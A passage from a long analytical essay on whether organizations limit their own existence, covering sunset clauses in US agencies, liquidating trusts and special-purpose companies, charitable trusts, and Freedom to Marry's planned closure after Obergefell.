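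Much of the difference probably comes from how the two researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman's method missed any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, such as the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave unemployed young men conservation work from 1933 to 1942. Many of his 1923 organizations had already survived their riskiest years. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that, in Lewis's data on newer agencies, the risk of termination was highest about five years after an agency began. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those agencies may be less durable.

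Kaufman and Lewis also defined the end of an agency differently. Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundaries around a group of people had disappeared. Lewis included agencies whose name, location and functions had all changed, even if their staff and some of their work continued. By his rules, the National Archives became a new agency in 1949, when it moved into another agency and received a new name and more duties. Boin and colleagues treated it as the same organization because it kept its leader, staff and building.

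Official records don't resolve this disagreement. The United States Government Manual's *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* (1996) lists all three kinds of change together, so researchers have to decide which entries count as the end of an agency.

The studies are easier to compare if we divide the number of endings in each by the combined years its agencies were open during the study. The table also includes the 63 federal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied, all of which began in Franklin Roosevelt's first presidential term.

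| Study | Agencies | Ended | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 | 3.9% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, followed to 2007 | 47 | 2.5% |

The agencies Lewis studied ended almost 12 times as often as those Kaufman studied. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll found an average across many studies of about 1.5% a year, which is between the two rates. At that average, about 17% of public bodies would end over 12 years, the usual interval between Texas reviews. This is almost the same as the 16% of Texas reviews that led to a closure, merger or transfer.

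The comparison is rough because Texas can also close agencies between reviews, review intervals vary, and the studies define endings differently. But the Texas totals give no clear reason to think that agencies with a sunset date end much more often than other public bodies.

Lewis's results also show why a high death rate among agencies is weak evidence of self-limitation. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it was founded. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. In many of these cases, an agency's opponents had probably gained enough power to close it.

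He also found that the risk of closure was about half as high for agencies created by statute as for those created by executive action. Closing a statutory agency usually takes another law, while a president can often undo an executive order alone. This is indirect evidence that the number of people who must agree to close an agency affects its chance of closing, and a sunset clause is supposed to change that number.

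### Testing the clause on New Deal agencies

Boin and colleagues tested the effect of sunset clauses more directly. They studied 63 organizations created under the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. Because these organizations all began under the same president, congressional majority and economic crisis, differences in their lifespans are less likely to reflect political differences at their founding.

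Eleven of the bodies had a sunset clause. The researchers counted a body as having one if the federal government's official directory mentioned a cutoff date or a fixed budget when the body was created. These 11 lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the other 52.

The averages differ by eight years, but they are a poor guide here because most of the New Deal bodies either ended early or lasted a long time. More than half were gone within 12 years, while 16 still existed in 2007. The full lifespans of those 16 are unknown, but longer than their ages in 2007.

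The researchers therefore used a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a body still open at the start of a given year will end during that year. Each time a body ended, the model compared its features with those of the bodies still open at the same age. If bodies with sunset clauses made up a tenth of those still open at each age but a fifth of those that ended, that would suggest that the clause goes with a higher risk. The 16 survivors count in these comparisons up to their age in 2007, so the researchers didn't have to guess when those bodies would end.

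In mathematical form, the hazard at age t is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(bS)

Here h₀(t) is the risk for an otherwise similar body without a clause, S is 1 for a body with a clause and 0 for one without, and b measures the effect of the clause. Bodies with a clause tend to end sooner if b is positive, and the clause makes no difference if b is zero.

In their simpler model, Boin and colleagues estimated b at 0.581, which means a 79% higher risk each year (e^0.581 ≈ 1.79). The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 0.413, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% lower risk to about four times the risk. When they accounted for the type of work each body did, the estimate fell to 0.509, with a standard error of 0.451. Neither result was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced a difference of this size even if the clause had no effect.

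The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. With a standard error of 0.413, a study like this would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if the true value of b were at least about 1.16, meaning that the clause more than tripled the yearly risk. If the clause raised the risk by 79%, the study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Only 11 bodies had a clause. Boin and colleagues stress that they had 1,854 yearly observations, but most of these are repeated observations of the same organizations.

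Lewis's larger sample points to a stronger effect. Agencies that he classified as temporary had about 3.7 times the yearly risk of being terminated that others had, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.9 to 7. This interval overlaps with the New Deal estimate, so both studies could be right if the true effect is between a doubling and a quadrupling of the risk.

Lewis's category consists of agencies with a temporary job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings institutions. These agencies may have closed because their work ran out, whether or not a law set a closing date.

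The New Deal data offer some support for this explanation. Eight relief organizations, created to deal with the severe poverty and unemployment of the 1930s, lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the other bodies. Boin and colleagues attribute the relief organizations' short lives to the easing of those problems, and think that sunset clauses had little or no effect. Political allies often closed the New Deal bodies, too. Of the bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress.

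### How bodies outlive their dates

Boin and colleagues suggest several ways an organization might survive its sunset clause, but they didn't test them. Its leaders may persuade their political patrons that an extension would benefit the patrons too. Employees may use the time before the deadline to prove their worth or find a new mission. The clause may also have been mainly symbolic, included to reassure critics when the founders wanted to create the organization.

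A sunset clause may also protect an organization from its opponents. Critics who expect it to close in five years have little reason to spend those years attacking it. By the time they realize it might be renewed, it may have found enough supporters to survive. In that case, the clause could lengthen the organization's life, and the New Deal estimates don't rule this out.

Legislators also have practical reasons to renew an agency. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing one is hard to reverse and can cost money in the short run, through severance pay and help for employees who need new jobs. If the agency's programs continue, somebody else has to run them. Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programs would survive its abolition. She cited a study of earlier proposals that estimated savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating her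 own office and staff.

O'Leary was defending her department, so she had a strong reason to emphasize the costs, but she identified a real weakness of sunset clauses. A sunset clause lets an agency close without a new law, but it doesn't remove the need for the agency's work or make closing the agency cheaper.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board is a clearer case of a government body that gave up its power. For about four decades, it decided which airlines could fly which domestic US routes and controlled their fares. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, believed that competition would serve passengers better. He used the board's authority to loosen its own restrictions and favored abolishing it.

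The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages. The board lost its authority over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares at the start of 1983. Each loss left it with less work to do and therefore a weaker case for renewal. It ceased to exist on 1 January 1985.

The government stopped controlling domestic routes and fares, which had been the board's main functions. The Department of Transportation took over most of the rest, including subsidies for flights to small communities, consumer protection and much of the regulation of international flights. Many of the remaining employees moved there too. Congress had funded the board through regular appropriations, so it had no endowment to give away, and the money for its surviving programs became part of the department's budget.

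Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board and set its end date, and could have let it continue. The transfers to the department make the third condition less clear-cut, but the department did not become another Civil Aeronautics Board, because the central power was gone. This is a reasonably good example of self-limitation if we treat Congress as the founder, but if we consider only the board, the date was an outside limit that its chairman happened to support.

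Kahn's support for abolition fits the idea of a limit in the goal, because he wanted a competitive airline industry and the board's continued existence was an obstacle to it. But he personally had little to lose, and less than the employees who stayed. He left in 1978 to become President Jimmy Carter's adviser on inflation, more than six years before the board closed.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

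The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had an end date from the beginning. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its founding treaty in Paris in 1951. They placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make it harder for France and Germany to prepare for another war with each other. Article 97 limited the treaty to 50 years. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 and expired on 23 July 2002.

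The member states could have agreed to extend the treaty. In 1991, the European Commission considered extending it or ending it early, but preferred to let it expire on schedule. This gave governments and companies more than a decade to prepare.

By 2002, the European Coal and Steel Community no longer had a separate leadership that might resist closure, because it had shared a single Commission with the other European Communities since 1967. When its founding treaty expired, coal and steel came under the general rules of the European Community, which had the same member states and Commission.

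The money also stayed within the European institutions. The Coal and Steel Community had raised funds through a levy on coal and steel producers. When its 50-year term ended, its remaining assets, worth about €1.6 billion, passed to the European Community as an endowment with no fixed end date. Member states reserved the earnings for research related to the two industries, through a new Research Fund for Coal and Steel.

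The Coal and Steel Community meets the first two conditions for self-limitation, because it could have continued and its founders set the limit. It fails the third, because a larger organization under the same management kept its money and took over its work. The member states could therefore let the Community expire on schedule without giving up much of what it did.

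## Trusts and companies created for one limited purpose

Founders can limit what an organization does by setting it up as a trust or company whose founding documents allow it one task and forbid others. If it does anything else, somebody can usually take it to court. A sunset clause, by contrast, limits how long an organization can last, but may leave it free to take on more work until then.

### How a trust works

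In a trust, the settlor provides property and states what it is for, the trustee holds and manages it, and the beneficiaries benefit from it. Suppose a woman leaves a lawyer $200,000 in her will to spend on her two nieces' education. The lawyer, as trustee, becomes the legal owner of the money but may not spend it on himself or on a cause he thinks worthier. If he does, the nieces can ask a court to make him repay it or to replace him.

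Most American states base their trust law on a model statute, the Uniform Trust Code. The version in the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* lets a settlor override most of the code's rules, but not the trustee's duty to act in good faith and follow the trust's purposes. The settlor also can't take away a court's power to change or end the trust.

Under the same code, which Vermont adopted in *Modification or termination of trust; proceedings for approval or disapproval*, a trust ends when no purpose remains to be achieved. The nieces' trust therefore ends when the second niece finishes her education, and the lawyer has to hand over whatever is left. The nieces can't simply agree to divide the money sooner. CALI's textbook chapter *Modification and Termination of Trusts* uses a similar example to explain that beneficiaries can't end a trust created by a will while an important purpose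 remains. A settlor who is still alive can usually end a trust if all the beneficiaries agree.

The lawyer may earn a fee for as long as the trust lasts, but he has no power to extend it. The people who can take him to court are waiting for the money, so they have a reason to make him finish. A public agency with a sunset date differs because the people it serves often want it to continue.

### Trusts that sell everything they own

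A bankrupt company may own land or legal claims that take years to turn into cash. A court can approve a plan that moves these assets into a liquidating trust. The trustee sells them and distributes the proceeds to the beneficiaries, who are usually the company's creditors.

The eCFR's *§ 301.7701-4 Trusts* sets the US tax rules for liquidating trusts. Such a trust's primary purpose must be to sell and distribute its assets, and everything else it does must be reasonably necessary for that. It loses its special tax status as a liquidating trust if the sale takes unreasonably long, or if its business activity grows so much that the original purpose is lost. The regulation doesn't force the trust to close when this happens.

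A ruling by the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, describes one of these trusts and the conditions it had to meet. Each condition blocks a different way for the trust to grow or drift:

- The trustee may not run a business except as far as the sale requires, so the trust can't become a revived version of the bankrupt company.
- The trustee must distribute income and sale proceeds at least once a year, apart from reasonable reserves. This prevents the trust from building up an endowment.
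- Cash awaiting distribution has to stay in bank deposits or other safe, short-term holdings, so the trust can't become an investment fund.
- The trust needs an end date, generally within five years of its creation. A court can extend it, but only for a limited time and only if the sale requires it.

The end date is the weakest of these conditions. The court had already extended this trust twice because of unresolved lawsuits, and the trustee planned to ask for a third extension, and more if necessary. The trust's rules limited extensions to three years in total unless the IRS ruled that more time would not affect the trust's tax status, which it did in April 2026.

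Another trust asked the IRS for a similar ruling on a two-year extension. These rulings don't show how often liquidating trusts run late, because a trust that finishes on time has no reason to request one. In the 2026 case, the delay had a specific cause, and the trustee had to keep selling and distributing what he could.

The IRS's written rules were once stricter. Under *Rev. Proc. 79-1* (1979), which the IRS soon replaced, a liquidating trust needed a fixed end date no more than three years away to get an advance ruling. But a short deadline can lead a company to transfer unsold assets instead of selling them. The Colorado Bar Association's *Liquidating Trusts as Grantor Trusts* (2020) describes companies that must wind up a subsidiary within three years to avoid tax. If some of the subsidiary's assets won't sell in time, it meets the deadline by transferring them to a liquidating trust.

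### The Resolution Trust Corporation

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) was a far larger liquidator. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings institutions, or thrifts, became insolvent after high interest rates and risky investments. Congress created the RTC in 1989 to take over failed thrifts, protect their depositors and sell what the thrifts owned. According to *Financial Audit* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the RTC closed 747 thrifts, which had $402 billion in assets when it took charge of them. On the RTC's last day, 31 December 1995, about $8 billion (2%) of those assets remained.

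A liquidator can finish selling its assets only if new ones stop arriving. If it sells a share s of its holdings and receives new assets worth I each year, holdings of A become (1 − s)A + I the next year, and they stop shrinking when they reach I/s. The holdings of a liquidator that sells 40% and receives $20 billion of new assets each year would settle at $50 billion. If the new assets then stopped arriving, its holdings would fall to about $4 billion in five years.

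Congress originally limited the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to thrifts that failed by August 1992. It later extended this limit to September 1993 and then to mid-1995, and raised the money available from $50 billion to $105 billion. Although these changes greatly enlarged the RTC's task, Congress moved its closing date up from the end of 1996 to the end of 1995, when the RTC closed.

In the simple model, the holdings never reach zero, and in practice the last assets are often the hardest to sell, so a liquidator needs somebody to take what is left. An earlier report, GAO's *Cleanup of the Thrift Industry*, cited the auditors' warning that the cleanup would not be finished when the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) closed.

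The FDIC (1995), the permanent agency that insures bank deposits, announced that it would take over the RTC's functions and outside contracts. In a joint notice, the two agencies said the FDIC would also become the receiver for thrifts whose affairs the RTC had not finished settling. Permanent RTC employees had certain rights to jobs at the FDIC, which gave them less reason to resist the closure.

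The remaining $8 billion went into a separate fund managed by the FDIC. The U.S. Code section *FSLIC Resolution Fund* requires this fund to close once it has paid its debts and sold its assets. Any money left over goes to the Treasury rather than the FDIC.

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) is a good example of self-limitation if we treat Congress as its founder. Congress could have extended it or given it new work. Only a small share of the assets the RTC had handled passed to a successor. But by the end it had little work left, so closing it was much easier than closing an agency at the height of its power.

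The Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* reports that critics accused the RTC both of dumping assets and of selling them too slowly. A closing date gives a liquidator a reason to sell quickly, even at a poor price. The RTC recovered about 85% of the value of the assets it seized, but that figure doesn't show whether a later closing date would have brought in more.

### Companies that may own only one thing

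Lenders use limited-purpose companies to keep a borrower from doing much besides repaying them. In securitization, a bank sells a large group of loans to a new company or trust, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. Payments on the loans then go to the investors. The new entity, often called a special-purpose company, has no other business, so the investors' income doesn't depend on whether the bank stays solvent. Property developers often put each building into its own special-purpose company for a similar reason.

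Judge Gropper listed many of the usual restrictions on these companies in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (2009). The table adds two other common ones, a purpose clause and a promise by creditors.

| Restriction | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| The purpose clause allows the company to own and run only one property or group of loans | Expansion into other businesses |
| The company may not borrow beyond its main loan and ordinary bills | Growth with borrowed money |
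| The company may not freely merge or sell its assets | Growth by merger, or swapping the original asset for another |
| The company must keep its affairs separate from those of its owner | Use of its assets to support the owner's other businesses |
| The owner may not freely amend the founding documents | Gradual removal of the other restrictions |
| An independent director or manager must agree before the company files for bankruptcy | Use of bankruptcy by the owner to postpone repayment |
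| Creditors promise not to force the company into bankruptcy, typically until a year and a day after it has repaid its investors | A forced bankruptcy over one unpaid bill |

Under the tax regulation, a trust that holds a fixed group of mortgages counts as a trust only if nobody has the power to vary its investments. The trustee therefore can't use the repayments to buy more mortgages, so the trust shrinks as homeowners pay off their loans, until no mortgages are left.

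Most of the other restrictions limit what a company does, and some help keep it in existence. The documents usually prohibit the company from liquidating itself, because the lender wants it to stay open until it has repaid the loan. They don't limit how many companies the same owner can create, so a developer whose companies may each own only one mall can still own hundreds of malls.

### Solvent companies in bankruptcy

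General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 shopping centers, and its group contained about 750 subsidiaries and affiliates. Its mortgages usually ran for three to seven years and left a large payment at the end, which it expected to cover with a new loan. The financial crisis of 2008 made new loans almost impossible to get. In April 2009, the parent company and 387 of its subsidiaries filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts.

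Lenders to about 20 of the subsidiaries asked Gropper to dismiss those cases. They argued that the subsidiaries were solvent, that none of their mortgages came due before March 2010, and that the whole point of making a company special-purpose was to insulate it from its owner's troubles.

Some of the subsidiaries needed the consent of two independent managers to file for bankruptcy. A corporate services firm had supplied people for this role, and at least two of them served on the boards of more than 150 subsidiaries. General Growth removed these managers from many of the boards and told them only after the bankruptcies had begun. It appointed two replacements with more relevant experience, who took part in the review that led to the filings.

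Gropper allowed the bankruptcies to continue. He called the dismissals "admittedly surreptitious", but the founding documents didn't forbid them and the replacements met the requirements of the job. The documents also required the independent managers to consider only the interests of the company and its creditors, as far as the law permitted. But Delaware law requires the directors of a solvent company to consider its shareholders, and the ultimate shareholder was General Growth, which needed its subsidiaries' cash. Lenders who thought an independent manager was there simply to vote against bankruptcy were mistaken.

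The replacements may not have changed the outcome. The two original managers remained on the boards of some subsidiaries and voted for bankruptcy there.

The separation between the companies protected the lenders better than the veto over bankruptcy did. Gropper stressed that his decision did not allow anyone to merge one subsidiary's assets and debts with those of another. He had already let the group use the subsidiaries' surplus cash, but in return he had given the lenders continued interest payments and a claim on that cash.

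General Growth managed nearly everything from Chicago, including leasing, accounting and cash. By List's criterion for agency, there is little reason to treat each mall company as an agent with its own goals, because the group's plans are enough to explain what the subsidiaries did. The restrictions governed parts of a larger organization whose managers could still decide what was best for the whole. When the group's interests diverged from the lenders', those managers looked for gaps in the documents.

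### What kind of veto courts will enforce

Other lenders have written tighter agreements. In 2020, the owner of a Chicago apartment building borrowed $26 million through a special-purpose company. The company's agreement required it to give the lender two business days' notice before replacing its independent manager, along with evidence that the new manager qualified. It also required the manager to ignore the interests of any wider group. These terms covered both gaps that General Growth had used.

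301 W North Avenue, LLC failed to repay its loan in October 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2024, a day before a hearing in the lender's foreclosure case, without asking its independent manager. The man who signed the petition later testified that he did not recognize her name. Judge Cleary (2025), in *In re 301 W North Avenue, LLC*, dismissed the bankruptcy because the manager had not consented. He refused to bar the company from filing again, since a properly chosen manager might agree to it.

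Cleary upheld the veto largely because the manager had a duty to consider the company's own interests and could have voted yes. In 2016, another judge in the same court had refused to enforce a veto that let a lender ignore those interests.

Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) reports an appeal against Cleary's decision and shows that courts disagree about such vetoes. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a veto held by a shareholder with close ties to a creditor, but in 2020 a Delaware bankruptcy judge declined to follow that decision. Courts have generally refused to enforce a complete ban on bankruptcy.

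The power to amend a company's governing documents can matter as much as a veto over bankruptcy. In a 2019 case, a borrower had agreed not to file for bankruptcy without its lender's consent. After defaulting, it amended its operating agreement to remove the requirement and then filed. The judge allowed the case to proceed, partly because he thought the restriction was invalid.

Lenders can therefore make bankruptcy harder for a special-purpose company, but they probably can't rule it out. Professional independent directors also have limited time for each company. The National Law Review notes that firms now supply them for a fee, and the manager in the Chicago case served more than 500 entities. She learned about the bankruptcy only when the lender's lawyers contacted her.

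### Charitable trusts that have done their job

A trust set up for someone's nieces closes when it has served its purpose, but a charitable trust might not. It has no particular beneficiaries, so a state's attorney general usually enforces it for the public, and no one stands to receive the remaining money when the work is done. If the original purpose becomes impossible, impractical, unlawful or wasteful, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose. Lawyers call this power cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

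A classic American example is *Jackson v. Phillips*, which the highest court in Massachusetts decided in 1867. Francis Jackson, an abolitionist who died in 1861, had left $10,000 for trustees to spend on publications and speeches that would turn public opinion against slavery. By the time of the decision, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. The court directed the money toward educating formerly enslaved people in the South, though it could have declared the trust finished and given the money to Jackson's heirs.

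Jackson might well have preferred this to enriching his relatives. But his trust's stated goal had a clear end point, and the money was still used for his cause after that goal was reached. Cy-près addresses Rosenwald's complaint about obsolete funds by giving them new purposes instead of closing them.

A settlor who wants a charitable trust to end should set a closing date and name the charities that will receive what is left. Returning the money to the family is harder to arrange. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an instruction to do so overrides a court's cy-près power only if it takes effect within 21 years of the trust's creation or returns the money to a settlor who is still alive.

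### Trusts that no longer have to end

For centuries, English and American law limited family trusts through the traditional rule against perpetuities. Every beneficiary's right to the property had to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. If someone created a trust in 2026, and the youngest relative then alive died at 90 in 2116, the deadline would be 2137. The rule didn't directly limit how long a trust could last, but in practice most family trusts had to end within about a century. Charitable trusts could last forever.

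Many US states have since relaxed or abolished the rule. South Dakota abolished it in 1983. A federal tax change in 1986 increased demand for long-lasting trusts, because a rich family could place a limited sum in one and avoid estate tax on it for generations. In 1995, Delaware abolished the rule for most trusts that don't hold land. Florida now allows some trusts to last 1,000 years.

Long-lasting trusts bring fees to local banks and lawyers, so state legislators had a reason to compete for them by abolishing the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. A settlor who disliked the rule in one state could often set up the trust in another. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach, in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to take advantage of abolition. They found no clear increase in trust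 business in states that abolished the rule but taxed the income of trusts from other states.

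## Campaigns that disbanded after winning

After slavery ended, a court decided what to do with Francis Jackson's antislavery trust. Campaign groups rarely have an outsider to judge whether they have won. Their own leaders decide, and those leaders usually stand to lose their jobs if they declare victory.

Freedom to Marry, a gay marriage group, was about to shut down in 2015 when the Wall Street Journal asked Douglas McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, about it. He said that successful activist groups typically find a new cause. His example, quoted in Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever*, was the March of Dimes, which moved from polio to birth defects.

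### One goal and a clear finish

Evan Wolfson, the lawyer who founded Freedom to Marry, made the case for same-sex marriage in his law school thesis in 1983. By Freedom to Marry's own account, he came to think that the cause needed an organization that worked on nothing else. In 2001, the Evelyn & Walter Haas Jr. Fund committed $2.5 million to the idea, the largest foundation grant the gay rights movement had received. The campaign launched in 2003.

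Wolfson's strategy defined victory as a decision by Congress or, more likely, the Supreme Court that would allow same-sex couples to marry nationwide. The campaign only had to win over enough states and voters to make that decision likely. Public support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 63% in 2015, and same-sex couples could marry in 37 states by the time the Court heard the deciding case. On 26 June 2015, the Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that the Constitution guarantees same-sex couples the freedom to marry.

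Few campaigns have as clear an end point as Freedom to Marry did, because a single Supreme Court ruling legalized same-sex marriage throughout the United States. The group's leaders didn't need to judge whether they had done enough, although they still had to choose to close.

### Eight months of winding down

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015), Wolfson promised his staff in January 2015, before the Court ruled, that he would pay them for at least three months after the decision. During those months they could work flexible hours and look for other jobs. He wanted them to concentrate on the campaign instead of worrying about what would happen when it ended.

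On 9 July more than a thousand people came to a party to celebrate the victory and mark the group's "going out of business". Wolfson and his team met the next morning to plan the shutdown. Most of the roughly 30 employees were to leave by December, and a few were to stay until February.

By the beginning of October, Freedom to Marry had stopped raising money, turned off its "donate" button and closed its Washington office. Employees had started to leave, and other organizations were eager to hire them. Days after the ruling, Wolfson received messages asking to hire his staff while he was marching in New York's pride parade. The closure therefore harmed most employees less than it would have harmed the staff of a group that had lost, or one whose skills nobody else needed.

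The remaining Freedom to Marry staff spent much of their time on records. Dallas Voice reports that they organized archives and wrote detailed analyses of how the campaign had worked, which they put on a new website for other movements to use. The group's papers went to Yale. The University of California, Berkeley, recorded an oral history of 23 interviews and nearly 100 hours, according to Price (2017), in *U. of California Berkeley*. The group sold its office furniture and had its last day on 29 February 2016.

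### Where the people and the money went

In *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened*, Wolfson explains that Freedom to Marry gave most of its remaining assets to partner organizations and used some of the rest to start a fund that helps campaigns for same-sex marriage in other countries. Freedom to Marry's biography of its founder, *Evan Wolfson*, describes him leading a team of former colleagues who continue this work, advising campaigns abroad under the name Freedom to Marry Global. Another nonprofit, Tides Advocacy, houses the fund.

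Some employees moved to Freedom for All Americans, a new group that sought laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. The group started in Freedom to Marry's New York office. WEAA's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?*, an NPR report, described it as "a kind of a reincarnation" with the same strategy and many of the same people.

This makes it harder to apply the third condition of the test for self-limitation, that the resources must not simply move to a copy. Freedom for All Americans had a different goal and leader, which counts against calling it a copy. But Wolfson doesn't name the partners that received the assets or say how much each got, so the new group may have received money as well as staff. The global fund kept the old name, founder and goal, though it received only part of the assets and works in countries where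 the goal has not yet been achieved.

On balance, Freedom to Marry limited itself, because it gave up its income, its offices and most of its assets when it could have kept them. It is a less clear case than Atlantic, because much of the agent carried on if we define the agent as the team of people instead of the legal organization.

### Why it did not take up a new cause

Employment discrimination was an obvious next cause for Freedom to Marry. In many states, same-sex couples could now marry but had no explicit legal protection if their employers fired them for being gay. Wolfson considered this a priority for the movement. His organization had experienced staff and a famous victory, so it could probably have raised money for the work.

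Evan Wolfson said he closed Freedom to Marry because he had built a campaign rather than a movement. In The Politic's *An Interview with Evan Wolfson, Founder and President of Freedom to Marry*, he described the organization as a way to drive one strategy within a much broader movement. He could close the campaign and still belong to the movement, which had many other goals and organizations. Associations Now's *Freedom to Marry Winds Down, but its Momentum Lives On* quotes him as saying on the day of the ruling that the group existed "to attain a specific big goal" and had now achieved it.

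Wolfson also thought that planning to close had helped the campaign succeed. "We weren't just going to flail around trying to keep ourselves in business," he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. We have only his opinion as evidence, but it is plausible. Partners may cooperate more readily with a group that won't compete with them for donors later, and employees have less reason to start projects mainly to keep the organization alive.

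It is also unclear how firm the plan to close was at the beginning. Wolfson said after the ruling that he had always intended to shut down. NPR reported at the time that closing had been the tentative plan for months, and The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, wrote that the group had "broadly hinted" at it. His promise about pay is better evidence than his later recollections because he made it in January 2015, five months before the decision. It suggests that he was already planning for closure by then, but it is weak evidence of what he intended in 2003.

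### Other marriage groups that closed

About a month after the ruling, the American Foundation for Equal Rights announced that it would close too. Its founders had created it to argue for same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court. It challenged Proposition 8, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry in California, and the case reached the Court in 2013. The justices decided it on procedural grounds, which restored that right in California but left open whether same-sex couples could marry nationwide.

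The foundation could have declared its goal met in 2013, but it took its campaign to Virginia and closed only once same-sex couples could marry nationwide. It promised its remaining resources to the wider struggle for equality and encouraged its supporters to follow its co-founder, Chad Griffin, to the Human Rights Campaign, the large advocacy group he then led.

PinkNews' *Equal marriage lobbying group shutting down after 20 years* (2016) reports that Marriage Equality USA, which activists in New York started in 1996, was shutting down and considered its mission accomplished. Activists formed a smaller group, the Vermont Freedom to Marry Task Force, in 1996 to win same-sex marriage in Vermont. The state legislature legalized it in 2009, but the group didn't announce its farewell until the last day of 2015, according to The Mountain Times' *Vermont Freedom to Marry organization says thank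 you and farewell*.

The Vermont group had reasons to stay open after 2009, since neither the federal government nor most other states recognized its members' marriages. But its stated mission concerned only Vermont. Even when a group has clearly reached its goal, its members may decide that the goal was really a larger one.

### Who defends the right now

Marriage campaigners knew that victories could be temporary. A Hawaii court ruled for same-sex couples in 1996, but voters changed the state constitution before the state's highest court could hear the appeal. After the Massachusetts ruling of 2003, advocates formed a coalition, MassEquality, to protect it. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 decision was much safer because state voters can't override the federal Constitution. Reversing it would take a constitutional amendment or a new Supreme Court ruling.

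Some people thought Freedom to Marry was closing too soon. One sociologist drew a comparison with school desegregation, which some Southern states resisted for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. *Close Up Shop and Go Elsewhere*, a 2016 essay in Nonprofit Quarterly, warned that victories need defending and pointed to more than 200 anti-LGBT bills in state legislatures that year. It mainly criticized donors who had cut their support for the whole movement after the marriage ruling. This is a stronger objection to donors leaving than to one campaign closing, since other groups can take over a single campaign's work but not that of a whole movement without donors.

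Other organizations took over the defense of same-sex marriage. Within days of the ruling, Griffin flew to Texas, where some clerks were refusing to issue licenses, and the legal group Lambda Legal set up a website to track problems. In 2022, more than six years after Freedom to Marry closed, Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act. It requires the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages and every state to recognize those performed in other states. It doesn't require states to issue licenses, so it would only partly replace the ruling if it were overturned.

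The ruling still has powerful opponents. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky clerk who had refused to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples and wanted the Court to overturn the ruling. *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned* (Miller, 2026) argued in June 2026 that the decision was an egregious example of judicial activism. The Advocate's *Samuel Alito blames marriage equality for America’s ‘decisive’ turn ‘against religious liberty’* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court justice criticized the decision in a new book in October 2026.

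General LGBTQ groups, including the Human Rights Campaign and state organizations, now do most of the work of defending marriage equality. The Human Rights Campaign's *Months After SCOTUS Refuses to Revisit Marriage Equality* marked the ruling's 11th anniversary. In *Yes, They’re Coming for Marriage*, Rohn (2026), who leads the state group OutFront Minnesota, considers marriage secure in Minnesota and under federal law but urges supporters to stay ready because of Alito's remarks and another case coming before the Supreme Court.

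The right has therefore survived for more than a decade without the organization that led the campaign for it. This doesn't prove that closing was the best choice, because nobody knows what Freedom to Marry would have achieved if it had stayed open. But closing was much easier to reconcile with its goal of protecting couples' right to marry because capable allies could defend the ruling. Without them, it would have had a good reason to continue.

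### The league that came back

A campaign can also close and reopen if its victory comes under threat, as the Anti-Corn Law League did in Victorian Britain. Richard Cobden and John Bright led the League against the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive by taxing imported grain. Parliament voted to repeal the laws in 1846, with the duties due to fall to a nominal level by 1849. The League disbanded in July 1846, but its members authorized its council in Manchester to call it back if protectionists tried to restore the duties.

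In February 1852 Lord Derby, the protectionist leader, became prime minister. The League revived within weeks and started raising money again. After an election that summer, Derby's government gave up on restoring the grain duties, and it fell in December. The League then lapsed because it no longer had an opponent.

After the Anti-Corn Law League closed in 1846, it stopped campaigning and raising money for nearly six years. But its leaders had kept a way to revive it, and they were still active in politics when they needed to do so. Staying open would have cost money every year, while keeping the option to revive the League cost almost nothing until a threat appeared. Reviving it would probably have been harder after 30 years, when the leaders had died and former donors had other interests.

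Freedom to Marry has no council in place to revive it, but its archive and former employees could help someone start a similar campaign fairly quickly.

### Missions that can be counted

A campaign can declare victory most easily when outsiders can check whether the campaign's mission is finished. An open-ended mission, such as protecting human rights, always leaves more to do.

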